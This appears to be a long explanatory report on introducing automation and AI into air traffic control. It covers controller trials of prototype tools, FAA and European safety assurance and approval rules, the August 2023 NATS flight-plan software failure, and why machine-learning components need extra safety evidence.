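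If software did all the conflict work across a whole sector and the provider used the extra capacity, the sector might hold 36 aircraft. Without the software, handling them would take more than two and a half times as much work as one controller has time to do. If the centre immediately stopped all new traffic and aircraft left at a steady rate, the number would take about 11 minutes to fall to 16, and A and B would already have passed each other by then.

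The Master Plan calls for the software to request help before it reaches its limits and return to level 3 or lower. At level 3 it still chooses and sends the instructions, so the controller has to supervise the traffic but not handle all of it by hand. This works only if the software detects early enough that it is nearing its limits, and it doesn't help if the system itself fails. On the day SMART launched, for example, a blown circuit and a cut backup line forced the FAA to pause flights in the Northeast. A provider could protect itself by accepting only as much traffic as its controllers could handle alone, but it would then lose most of the extra capacity from automation.

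According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay about EASA's draft guidance, the guidance also includes "delegated oversight", in which a separate system monitors the software instead of a person. That system would not get bored, but it would need its own safety evidence, and it could share a blind spot with the software it checks if both relied on the same data.

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations has a long-standing policy that automation should assist controllers and let them stay aware of the traffic. It opposes increases in workload unless there is proof that people and software together can cope, including when something goes wrong. It also wants the law to be clear about what controllers are responsible for when they use automated systems.

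Under EASA's 2024 paper, the user remains accountable at every level up to 2B, where the AI makes some decisions without the user's prior approval. A controller could therefore have to answer for a turn that the software chose and sent while the controller was dealing with another aircraft. For level 3, EASA recognised that it would have to reconsider who is accountable. In its 2026 paper, EASA tells authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and advises them to ask whether the person could realistically perform their role when things go wrong.

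## What tests of AI tools with controllers have found

Researchers can partly answer EASA's question of whether a person could realistically do their part when things go wrong by using a simulator. In a human-in-the-loop simulation, controllers handle simulated traffic while other people or software act as the pilots. Researchers run similar traffic with and without a tool and compare workload, conflicts and the controllers' opinions.

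Most of the tools tested so far are prototypes. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that current tools warn controllers of conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest what to do. The team comes from the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, Britain's main air navigation service provider. European projects grade a tool's maturity on a nine-step scale of technology readiness levels. At level 2 researchers have worked out a concept, at level 6 they have demonstrated it in realistic conditions, and at level 9 it works in service.

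### Advice in a controller's own style

MAHALO, a SESAR project that finished in 2022, tested whether controllers accept advice more readily when it resembles what they would have done themselves, and whether they accept it more readily when the software explains it. The team called the first property conformance and the second transparency. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* names the combinations of the two. For example, it calls strange advice with no explanation "stupid AI" and the right advice with no explanation "confusing AI".

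The software combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The SESAR Joint Undertaking says the team trained it on controllers' performance, strategies and physiological data. Sixteen en route controllers from the Swedish provider LFV then took part in trials at Malmö in March and April 2022, according to MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed* (2022). Italian controllers also tested the system.

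The researchers first measured how much distance each controller liked to leave between aircraft. In the main experiment, every controller received three kinds of advice on resolving conflicts: personal, modelled on that controller's own solutions; group, modelled on the controllers as a group; and "optimal", which aimed for a set separation distance. The screen showed the advice as a simple line, on a diagram of the available solutions, or on that diagram with a written explanation.

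*Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, a summary on the EU's CORDIS research website, reports that controllers often responded better to personal advice but sometimes preferred the group or optimal version. Explanations had no strong effect. The team used machine learning for the group and optimal advice but a synthetic method for the personal advice, so the trial could not show how well machine learning imitates an individual.

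The researchers then grouped the controllers by how close their usual separation distance was to the one the optimal advice aimed for. Those whose usual distance was close to it responded as well or better when the software explained more, and they accepted the advice more often than the others. The explanation may simply have helped controllers see whether they agreed. The team made this comparison after finding no strong overall effect, so the pattern is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as a result.

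How often controllers accept a tool's advice is a flawed measure of success because, as the MAHALO team acknowledged, a good explanation of bad advice should make a controller reject it. It would be more useful to measure how often controllers accept good advice and reject bad advice, which requires researchers to include some bad advice on purpose.

MAHALO also raised a doubt about workload. Its software always moved only one of the two aircraft, while some controllers preferred to turn both slightly. A controller who has already thought of a solution must also read the software's and compare the two. This extra work would reduce the time that level 2 of the Master Plan is meant to save.

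JARVIS, a SESAR 3 project, has since run a comparison that could show how much of any benefit comes from machine learning and how much from having advice at all. On 24–28 March 2025 (ENAC, 2025), eight en route controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, handled traffic at the French civil aviation school ENAC. They worked with conflict detection alone, with added advice from AI trained on controllers' decisions, and with added advice from a method based on expert judgement. According to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*, SESAR said afterwards that it was too early to give even provisional results.

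### Handing over some of the flights

CODA, another SESAR 3 project, gave whole flights to the software instead of offering advice. It used scalp sensors to estimate a controller's workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance, and combined these estimates with forecasts of traffic and upcoming tasks. If it predicted an overload, it proposed that an AI assistant take over certain flights, such as one crossing the sector without coming near other traffic. In one mode, the controller had to approve each handover. In the other, the software took the flights automatically and the controller could take them back.

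*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes a test of an AI tool by four controllers in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025. They spoke by radio to people playing pilots, and yellow circles on the screen marked the flights under AI control. Traffic built up gradually in one scenario, fell gradually in another, and rose in two sudden peaks in the third.

The controllers were more vigilant and less stressed and tired with CODA, and there were fewer conflicts in peak traffic, but their mental workload did not change significantly. Bonelli attributes this partly to learning a new system and partly to the need to keep watching the AI's flights. This is some evidence that supervision takes effort, which the previous section's capacity estimates left out. The trial also measured no increase in the number of flights handled, although the project still expects one.

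Four controllers are too few to support firm conclusions. If a tool had no effect and each controller's score rose or fell at random, all four scores would move in the same direction one time in eight. CODA was also at readiness level 2. The project covered the handover system, not the AI assistant that would control the flights, so its results are evidence about how to share work with an assistant but provide very little evidence about whether an assistant could control traffic well.

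### How one method resolves a conflict

Agent Mallard is a prototype from Project Bluebird, the partnership between NATS, Exeter and the Turing Institute. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*. They designed it for airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes, with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to each side. This leaves far fewer options to search. A controller who can choose any heading in steps of 5 degrees has 72 headings for each aircraft before considering height or speed, while Mallard chooses among a few lanes, levels and speeds.

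The earlier example, in which A flies east and B flies north at the same height, shows how the method works. Mallard repeats this cycle every few seconds:

1. **Read the traffic.** Mallard receives the position, velocity and flight plan of every aircraft in the sector, and of those due to enter within 15 minutes.
2. **Plan each flight as if it were alone.** The plan takes the aircraft to its preferred height, along its route and down to the height agreed with the next sector.
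3. **Run the plans forward.** A digital twin, a detailed computer model of the airspace, simulates up to an hour of traffic. It predicts that A and B will pass 2.8 miles apart, less than the 5-mile minimum.
4. **Try a remedy.** Mallard goes through a ranked list of strategies based on controllers' expertise, usually changing both flights. If both move to their left-hand lanes, they pass 2.1 miles apart, so it rejects that. If both move right, they pass 7.8 miles apart.
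5. **Try to break the remedy.** The twin repeats the simulation with different winds, slow pilots and a loss of communication in which every aircraft follows its last instruction for 15 minutes. If a stronger tailwind takes A from 480 to 490 knots, the distance is still 6.9 miles. Moving only A to the right would have given 5.3 miles in the first simulation but 4.5 with the stronger wind.
6. **Check everyone else.** If B's new lane brings it too close to a third aircraft, Mallard tries to resolve that conflict too. If it cannot do so within a limited number of steps, it goes back and tries another remedy for A and B.
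7. **Send the instructions.** Mallard ties each one to a condition, such as two aircraft being more than 5 miles apart, so that the instruction still makes sense if a flight runs early or late.

Mallard starts with the most efficient plans and changes only the parts that cause conflicts, until it has a plan that keeps every aircraft apart. It does this without a reward to maximise. Step 5 blocks unsafe advice by stopping Mallard from issuing anything that has failed in simulation. This protects only against problems that the digital twin simulates, so a plan that passed every test could still fail if an aircraft climbed without permission.

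A reinforcement-learning system would instead learn its choices from a score that might deduct points for lost separation and extra miles. Kent and colleagues list two objections to such systems. People find it hard to see why the software chose an action, and some systems make constant small changes to heading or speed that pilots could not reasonably follow by voice. *Solution space path planning* (2026), which develops another search method for the same task, also concludes that machine learning is far from ready for controllers to use for this work.

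The evidence for Mallard is preliminary. UK controllers who walked through its decisions found them similar to expert reasoning, and it resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios. Nobody has yet reported a comparison of controllers' performance with and without it.

### Software on the trainees' course

Two other Bluebird prototypes, neither of which uses machine learning, have undergone a harder test. New NATS controllers take a five-month basic course in which they direct traffic in an invented sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues copied the course's exercises into their digital twin and asked NATS instructors to grade the prototypes much as they grade trainees. One prototype, Hawk, follows rules drawn from training materials and interviews with controllers. The other, Falcon, repeatedly adjusts planned paths to find safe, efficient ones.

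Each program controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises that its designers had not seen. Instructors wrote a report on every run, and a separate assessor gave the final grades.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
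| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Hawk improved because its developers acted on the instructors' comments. After instructors wrote that its plans seemed short-term, the developers changed its rules so that it found conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in advance. It still failed overall because a candidate must be satisfactory in every skill.

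The assessors recorded no loss of separation in their comments on either program, so a study that counted only such losses would have missed the safety failures. The assessors wanted the software to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that remain safe if no others follow. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the height of another. A controller who clears it to 1,000 feet below the other has ensured separation even if the radio then fails. Clearing it all the way up, with the intention of turning the other aircraft a minute later, would make separation depend on a second message getting through.

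The grades involve judgement, so the team checked how closely instructors agreed. At least seven instructors separately scored each of 19 recordings, some of software and some of human trainees. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), which is far better than chance, but instructors could still disagree over a single grade. They agreed about as well on the software as on the trainees.

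The examination left out radio communication and human factors, such as recovering from mistakes, and the programs sent instructions directly to the simulator. So Hawk failed an easier version of a course that human trainees take at the start of their training.

### Turning speech into data

Speech recognition could spare controllers typing the instructions they have just given by voice. The software transcribes the instruction, picks out the callsign, the type of command and the value, and enters them in the aircraft's label on the radar screen. It makes fewer mistakes when it is given the likely instructions in advance, so German researchers linked it to an arrival manager.

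An early version, for the approach airspace around Düsseldorf, gave some of the clearest measurements. *Reducing Controller Workload by Automatic Speech* reports that controllers spent a third as much time clicking with the tool as without it. It attributes two more landings an hour and about 60 litres less fuel per flight to the lighter workload. The reduction in clicking follows directly from what the tool does, but the extra landings are less certain to carry over elsewhere because they require a queue of aircraft and a controller who uses the spare time to space them more closely.

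Later work applied speech recognition in other settings. The HAAWAII project developed a general framework that could also highlight an aircraft's callsign on the screen (Motlicek, Wiese and colleagues, 2023). Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues tested speech recognition with controllers from the Austrian provider Austro Control, comparing it with entering every clearance by mouse. For the same task, Ahrenhold, Helmke and colleagues (2023), in *Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels*, report improved safety and lower workload. Rinaldi, Murauskas and colleagues tested it in simulated airport towers with 22 controllers from four European providers. The SESAR Joint Undertaking has also run tests at readiness level 6, well above CODA's level. In one, controllers spoke their data link messages instead of selecting them from menus.

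Recognition errors give controllers the added task of checking the software's output. If a controller gives 150 instructions an hour and the software recognizes 97% of them correctly, four or five labels an hour will be wrong unless the controller notices and corrects them. A wrong label can be worse than an empty one because it looks complete and other tools will use it.

Newer systems also transcribe pilots' speech. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) describes a language model that transcribes both controller and pilot and compares the values they state, so it could catch a pilot reading back the wrong altitude. One step takes about 0.8 seconds and a three-step check about 2.4 seconds, which is fast enough to correct a readback before the aircraft has moved far. The work so far is a case study of the model's output and has not involved controllers.

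Response time matters more near a runway. *AIRHILT* (Garib and Kambhampaty, 2025) combined speech, camera images and ADS-B data in a simulator to warn of two aircraft using the same runway. The assistant took an average of 7.7 seconds to give its first warning, and speech recognition alone took about 5.9. In 7.7 seconds, an aircraft landing at 140 knots covers about 0.3 nautical miles.

### Forecasting difficult traffic

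A sector with ten aircraft in level flight on parallel routes may be easier to manage than one with six that are climbing and crossing. Counting aircraft misses this difference in complexity, which is hard to define. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026), also from Project Bluebird, argues that researchers can measure complexity directly only through the workload controllers experience. Its method predicts which pairs of aircraft will have relevant interactions over the next 45 minutes and uses those pairs as a proxy for complexity. This fits Welch and colleagues' workload model, in which the work of handling conflicts comes from pairs of aircraft.

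According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *ASTRA*, the SESAR 3 project of that name aimed to predict these hotspots an hour in advance, compared with about 20 minutes for present tools. CORDIS's *AI-enabled tactical FMP hotspot prediction and resolution* explains the method. The team took past flight plans from EUROCONTROL and generated artificial ones to add more difficult situations. The software predicts each aircraft's path, groups aircraft that will interact and scores the complexity of each group. A reinforcement-learning program then suggests what to do by ranking possible changes to route, height or speed and picking the aircraft to change.

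In *A machine learning framework for predicting and resolving complex tactical air traffic* (2026), De Bortoli, Koopman and colleagues trained and tested four versions of their program on thousands of past hotspots. The version that could use every type of change resolved the largest share of hotspots, but the version that changed only altitudes did best overall. On some measures, the programs did worse as hotspots became more complex.

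Flow managers, controllers and supervisors then tested ASTRA in real-time simulations, which Gauci, Koopman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction*. ASTRA's solutions reduced controllers' workload, increased capacity and safety, and in most cases saved fuel. The workload result is better than CODA's, perhaps because ASTRA removes difficult traffic before it reaches controllers, so they have nothing extra to supervise. But some of the work moves to the flow manager, who has to arrange the changes with others. Participants asked for better coordination and more realistic scenarios, so the size of the benefit in a real centre is still uncertain.

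### What a simulator leaves out

Simulators are good for comparing two tools under the same conditions and for exposing controllers to dangerous situations safely, but they are a less reliable guide to live traffic. MAHALO's simulator could model wind and slow responses from pilots, but the team left out some of the simulator's features to keep the experiment controlled, according to MAHALO's *Project Deliverables*. That made the comparison fairer and the traffic easier to predict. The Bluebird team checked its digital twin by replaying instructions from real training sessions. In each exercise, at least 92% of the aircraft stayed within 2.5 miles and 500 feet of their original paths, but those paths came from the training college's simulator rather than from real flights.

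Rare events are harder to test for. In one assessment, Hawk handled only 90 minutes of traffic. A system that loses separation twice an hour, which would be disastrous in service, still has about a 5% chance of getting through 90 minutes without a loss. To show with 95% confidence that losses happen less than once in 10,000 hours, researchers would need 30,000 hours without one, or more than three years of continuous simulation.

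Researchers cannot keep controllers at a screen long enough to test procedures in large numbers of simulated traffic and weather conditions. Kent and colleagues describe how NASA researchers ran such tests with software that imitated the controllers. This can uncover unusual combinations of events, but the software will not reproduce boredom or excessive trust unless somebody programs it to.

Those changes in behaviour take time, but CODA's trial lasted five days and the JARVIS sessions three. The very reliable tool in the previous section's example gave a controller one bad solution in about 2,000 shifts, so trials this short would probably not include one. Researchers can insert errors more often to see who catches them, but controllers who meet several in a morning soon learn to look for them. Loss of skill from lack of practice would also appear only after months or years of normal use.

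### From the simulator to the control room

EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre uses AI for traffic planning and controller training. It has used neural networks to predict traffic since 2018, and Santurbano called this the first operational use of AI in air traffic management anywhere in a keynote. DFS's upper-airspace centre at Karlsruhe has used Maastricht's flow management tool, which combines traffic prediction with sector and staff planning, since 2023. Maastricht also uses speech recognition and eye-tracking to train controllers, according to ATC Network's *Eurocontrol MUAC demonstrates training developments at Airspace World 2026* (2026). A mistake by a planning or training tool can waste effort or mislead a planner, but it does not send an instruction to an aircraft.

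The centre's present tools only detect conflicts, but it is developing a system called ARGOS to help resolve them. ARGOS would show the controller all the conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones and, in certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out itself, according to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*. Carvell and colleagues consider it the closest anyone has come to automating controllers' decisions, but in January 2026 they wrote that it was not yet in operation and relied on heuristics, or rules of thumb, instead of the latest AI. Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, distinguishes automation that engineers develop closely with its users from automation that makes more of the decisions, leaves people to monitor it and takes too little account of their needs.

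TADA, another SESAR 3 tool, is meant to propose paths for arriving aircraft and show controllers when to give each instruction. In workshops, approach controllers helping to design it said the highest level of automation they would prefer for their present jobs was decision support, which is level 1 in the Master Plan, according to CORDIS's *Terminal Airspace Digital Assistant*. The plan's target for 2035 is level 2.

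## How a new air traffic system is shown to be safe

Before a provider puts a new tool into daily use, it has to work out what could go wrong, judge how serious and how likely each failure would be, and gather evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. This process is called safety assurance, and American and European providers follow broadly the same steps. Engineers designed the methods for conventional software, so machine learning needs extra evidence, which the next section covers.

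### One hazard, step by step

The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) covers the Air Traffic Organization, the branch that runs air traffic control. A hypothetical new system, for example, might combine radar and ADS-B reports into a single position for each aircraft on the controller's screen.

A panel of controllers, engineers and other specialists first describes the system's purpose, users, equipment, procedures and operating environment. If the panel defines the system too narrowly, it can miss a hazard. For example, if the description leaves out the line that carries reports from a distant radar, the panel might not consider what happens when those reports arrive late.

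Suppose the software displays late position reports as if they were current. An aircraft at 480 knots covers about 2.7 nautical miles in 20 seconds, so a 20-second-old report shows it 2.7 miles behind its true position. If the screen shows it 5 miles behind another aircraft, the real gap is only 2.3 miles. The hazard is that the controller sees an aircraft in the wrong place. Possible causes include a late report and a spoofed satellite signal.

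The panel then grades severity on a five-step scale from minimal to catastrophic, which means an accident with at least one death. In the FAA's standard example, this hazard is "major" because pilots have to act in good time to avoid a collision, but a collision never becomes imminent. Losing an aircraft's position is only minimal or minor if controllers have another source for it. A wrong position is worse because controllers have no reason to look for another source.

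When grading severity, the panel may count only protections that are already in use and have proved effective. The short-term conflict alert would be a poor protection to rely on here, because it would calculate the miss distance from the same wrong position.

Engineers next estimate likelihood. If they expect late reports once in 50,000 hours of operation, and another aircraft is close enough to matter in one case out of 20, the harmful outcome should occur about once in a million hours. The FAA classes this as "remote", a band from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million. A matrix combines severity and likelihood into high, medium or low risk. The FAA may not introduce a change while any of its hazards remains high risk. It can accept a medium risk but must monitor it, and recommends reducing it further.

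The FAA prefers to reduce a risk by changing the design to remove the hazard. Its next choices, in order, are an automatic safety device, a warning, and procedures and training. For example, to guard against outdated position reports, the software could discard any report more than a few seconds old and flag any aircraft whose radar and ADS-B positions disagree. Engineers would test both safeguards by feeding the system late reports. Telling controllers to watch for odd positions would not normally be enough by itself.

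Once the system is running, its managers compare its performance with the panel's prediction. The FAA tells them to track an event that is milder and more frequent than the worst outcome, such as the two positions differing by more than half a mile. If the results are worse than predicted, the manager who accepted the risk can recall the panel or accept the observed risk as the new prediction, provided it is not high. The second option avoids withdrawing a useful system because its results were slightly worse than predicted, but it also lets a manager change the prediction to match the results.

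### Who approves a system in the United States

The panel records its findings and a monitoring plan in a safety risk management document. A routine change needs only a short statement of why it creates no hazard. New air traffic control systems, new functions in decision support tools and prototypes in live use usually need a full panel. Lawmakers asked the FAA whether SMART had a signed document before its launch. In an emergency, engineers can install a temporary fix first, but they must report it within two days and assess its risk within 30.

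The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Guidance for System Acquisitions* (2022) divides approval of the systems the agency buys among four parties, any of which can stop a system from entering service. The programme office decides whether the supplier has met the contract, and an investment board decides whether to pay. Even if the supplier has met the contract, the managers who accept the risk still decide whether the system performs safely enough. A safety office checks that the system meets all its safety requirements.

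A system's safety documents must be approved before the in-service decision that puts it into use, such as the decision at Charlotte for the full version of TFDM, the airport surface scheduler.

All four approvers work for the FAA, as does the regulator, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service. This service is a separate branch that oversees the Air Traffic Organization, but both answer to the head of the FAA, who is also responsible for delivering new systems on time. The service must approve certain types of change and the protections against any hazard initially rated high risk. For many other hazards, managers in the Air Traffic Organization can approve the protections themselves. A panel that rates a hazard medium instead of high may therefore remove the need for approval from outside the Air Traffic Organization.

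### Two approvals in Europe

European Union law requires each country to separate its air traffic regulator from its provider, at least in function. In Germany, DFS runs air traffic control and a federal supervisory authority oversees it. France is closer to the American arrangement, since DSNA and the directorate that oversees it both belong to the national civil aviation authority.

Regulation 2017/373, which has applied since January 2020, governs changes to a provider's people, procedures and equipment. The provider notifies the regulator of a planned change and prepares a safety assessment. The regulator then decides, based on the risk, whether to review the change. If it does, the provider must wait for approval; otherwise, the provider can go ahead based on its own assessment.

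In 2023 the EU added separate rules for equipment. Previously, manufacturers and providers themselves declared that equipment met the requirements. Regulation 2023/1768 now sets three ways to show compliance, depending on what the equipment does.

| Equipment | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| Communication between controllers and pilots, and systems controllers use to separate aircraft or prevent collisions | EASA, which issues a certificate |
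| Ground communication, navigation and surveillance equipment | A design organisation that EASA has approved, which declares that it complies |
| Other air traffic management equipment | The provider that uses it, or an approved design organisation |

The new position display would need a certificate from EASA. Every centre that bought it would still have to assess the change under Regulation 2017/373, because a display that works well in one centre could fail in another with older radars or different procedures.

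The value of the regulator's review depends on how many changes it examines. The United Kingdom kept its own version of Regulation 2017/373 after leaving the EU. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) commissioned from an outside panel, reports that the CAA audited 96 of the 309 changes NATS notified it of from 2019 to 2023. After 2018, the team overseeing NATS's en route service had two engineering inspectors, down from three, though airport inspectors also helped. The panel considered this staffing limited for the number of complex systems involved.

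### How carefully engineers must check the software

A hazard assessment shows how much harm a software fault could do. The software standard then sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check the program. RTCA publishes the standard as DO-278A and EUROCAE publishes it as ED-109A, so a supplier can use one set of evidence in both the US and Europe.

The standard has six assurance levels, from AL1, the most demanding, to AL6, for software that cannot affect safety. It adapts DO-178C, the standard for software on board aircraft. AL3 corresponds to the DO-178C level for failures with major effects, so the position display would probably need AL3 or a level close to it.

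Developers write down what the software must do, then turn this into a detailed design and then into code. They link each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. The links show which requirements lack code or tests. At the higher levels, people who did not write the software must do more of the checks.

Developers also measure how much of the code their tests have run. Suppose the display's code discards a report if it is more than five seconds old or if the position has jumped by more than a mile.

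- At AL3, the tests must run every statement in the code. One test with an old report is enough for this rule.
- At AL2, they must also try each decision both ways, which adds a test with a good report that the software keeps.
- At AL1, they must show that each condition can change the outcome independently. This adds a third test, with a fresh report whose position has jumped.

Even if the check for jumps did not work at all, the measures for AL3 and AL2 could still show full coverage. Tests written from the requirements should catch the fault, but only if somebody wrote down the requirement and tested it.

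Many providers buy software that suppliers wrote for other customers without the DO-278A standard in mind. For such software, the FAA's *Safety Risk Management Guidance for System Acquisitions* (2018) includes a gap analysis, in which engineers compare the supplier's evidence with the standard to find what is missing.

Engineers have good reason to expect fewer faults in AL1 software than in AL5 software, but none of the six assurance levels comes with a failure rate that they can enter in the hazard assessment.

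### Why testing cannot supply the number

Running the software and counting failures can measure the rate of common failures but not of very rare ones, as the example of the Hawk prototype showed.

If software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

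e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours. The table applies the same formula to the FAA's likelihood bands.

| To show that a failure is at most | Rate per hour must be below | Hours without a failure | Time on one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
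| Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

If all 20 en route centres in the contiguous United States ran the same software around the clock, they would take about 170 years to reach 30 million hours of operation. One failure in that time would raise the required total to about 47 million hours.

Simulators can run faster than real time, but they test only the situations somebody has programmed. The formula also assumes that the test conditions match those in service and that the software stays the same. An update can introduce a new fault, so hours spent running the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

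When a hazard assessment puts the likelihood of a software fault at one in 10 million hours, the figure rests largely on engineering judgement. This is a good reason to base the rigour of development on how much harm a failure could do, as the FAA does, because panels can judge harm more reliably than the likelihood of an undiscovered fault. It is also a reason to add protections that do not depend on the same software. The FAA warns its panels against assuming that something will not happen because it has not happened before.

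### One flight plan in August 2023

On 28 August 2023, one valid flight plan stopped FPRSA-R, software that NATS had used since 2018 and that had handled more than 15 million other plans. FPRSA-R receives flight plans from EUROCONTROL, finds the part of each route that lies in UK airspace and passes the details to controllers' workstations.

The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. EUROCONTROL had added extra points to the route, as it normally does, so the software had both the original list and a longer one. According to the CAA review, it then went through these steps:

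1. It found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace.
2. It looked for the exit point in the longer list. The first two candidates were not in the airline's original plan, so it rejected them.
3. It tried the next candidate, DVL, which stands for Deauville in France. The original plan also contained DVL, so the software accepted it.
4. The DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, thousands of miles before the aircraft reached Britain. The software now had a flight that left UK airspace before entering it.
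5. It treated this as corrupt data and shut itself down so that nothing false would reach controllers.

The backup took over, received the same plan and also stopped, so both systems were down within about 20 seconds. They had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which protected them against a hardware fault, but they ran the same software. The FAA's manual uses two computers running the same software as its example of a common cause failure, in which one fault disables several parts of a system at once.

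More than 3,000 route points around the world share an abbreviation with another, and NATS knew about the problem. Its specification required the software to handle duplicates, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left the necessary logic out of the code. Linking every requirement to code and a test is meant to catch such an omission. Both companies told the panel that tests before the software entered service could not reasonably have found this exact case, because it needed an unusual combination of points and routes. The panel still expected the companies' checks to have caught the missing logic.

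By the same formula, the record of 15 million plans could also show only that fewer than about one plan in 5 million would stop the system. At the busy rate of 800 plans an hour, the system could still stop as often as about once every 260 days.

Much of that record may not have applied to the software in use. In June 2024, NATS found that the 2018 version had a separate check that would have flagged the plan as nonsensical and sent it to a person while the software processed the rest. Frequentis Comsoft largely rewrote the software in 2021 for a change to Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked the check. The regulator had audited neither version because it thought the changes were unlikely to create significant safety risks.

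### A safe shutdown and 700,000 passengers

The regulator's judgement about safety proved correct. Controllers kept working from stored flight data covering up to the next four hours, staff entered changes by hand, and nobody reported a safety incident directly caused by the failure. But staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00 and had lowered the limit to 30 by 13:00. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million.

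Restarting the software did not help, because the system that delivers flight plans kept each plan at the front of its queue until FPRSA-R confirmed processing it. Every time engineers reconnected the two systems, FPRSA-R received the same plan and shut down again. Both systems were working as designed, and no engineer at NATS understood the connection between them well enough to see the problem.

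The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not contact the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours after the failure. The supplier then took about 30 minutes to find the solution, which was to move the plan to a different queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after it had stopped, and NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

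NATS defended the shutdown as the safest response. The software could not distinguish one faulty plan from many, and skipping a plan could corrupt later messages that amended it. The panel concluded that the system should instead have set the plan aside and continued. The 2018 version would have done much the same, which strengthens the panel's case.

The hazard methods described above would not necessarily have led to a better design. Under the FAA's rules, for example, a common cause failure automatically counts as high risk only if its effect could be catastrophic. A shutdown that keeps aircraft safely on the ground is far less severe than that, however many people it strands. Safety assessments measure harm to people and aircraft, so a system can pass one and still be poorly designed for airlines and passengers.

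### What the inquiry recommended

The panel made 34 recommendations. It asked NATS to review how it checks software, including whether its suppliers test enough before delivery, and to explain which of its systems have backups that run different software. NATS already uses different software in the backups for radar and aircraft radio. NATS said cost was the main obstacle to doing this for more systems, and neither it nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of a provider that did so for flight plans.

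The panel's main recommendation to the regulator was to consider lost capacity as well as safety when choosing which systems to audit. It also told the regulator to check whether it had enough staff to oversee NATS and was examining enough changes.

The panel accepted that some remedies would cost too much. NATS estimated that replacing most of the automatic processing with typing would take about 200 more staff, cost £10.75 million a year and introduce more errors. Keeping specialist engineers on site at all times would take 102 more people and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel suggested doing this only in busy periods, such as the summer. Having an engineer on site would probably have shortened the August 2023 failure, but the engineer would still have needed the supplier's help to find the cause.

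The CAA's *Final Status Update on CAP3193 Recommendations* (June 2026) reported that the organisations concerned had completed all 34 recommendations or made them part of their continuing work. Replacing the software will take longer. NATS once planned to have the replacement in service by 2015, but by the time of the review the date had slipped to 2030. The panel expected the last staff who know the old system well to have retired by then.

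## Extra safety evidence for machine learning

An engineer who traced each requirement to its code could have found the gap that stopped NATS's flight plan software in 2023. Engineers can't do this with a trained model, because its behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data, and no single number corresponds to a requirement.

### Why requirements no longer lead to code

A small neural network that forecasts traffic in a sector might take 20 inputs, such as the time of day, the wind and the number of flight plans through neighbouring sectors. The inputs pass through two layers of 50 units each, and a final unit outputs the forecast number of aircraft. The network contains 3,651 fitted numbers. Its code only multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero, and the same code could forecast house prices if it used different fitted numbers.

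A single forecast runs every statement in that code, which is all the test coverage that assurance level AL3 requires. Developers could replace all 3,651 numbers and coverage would still be complete, though the forecasts would be nonsense. Tests against the requirements would catch this, but they check only a few of the possible inputs. With ordinary software, engineers can also read the code to judge how it will handle the rest.

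According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, training breaks the link between broad and detailed requirements, because the most detailed description of the model is the network itself. Failure analysis is also harder, since engineers may be unable to identify a model's odd behaviour in advance. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, which Congress required in 2018, had already found the same gap in ground systems, where existing software practices set no requirements for learning from data.

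The older methods still work for the code that runs the network, the computer and the screen, but they don't cover the data or the training. EASA addresses this gap with learning assurance, which is evidence that developers built a machine-learning component from suitable data and that it performs as required within stated conditions.

### Conditions of use and data

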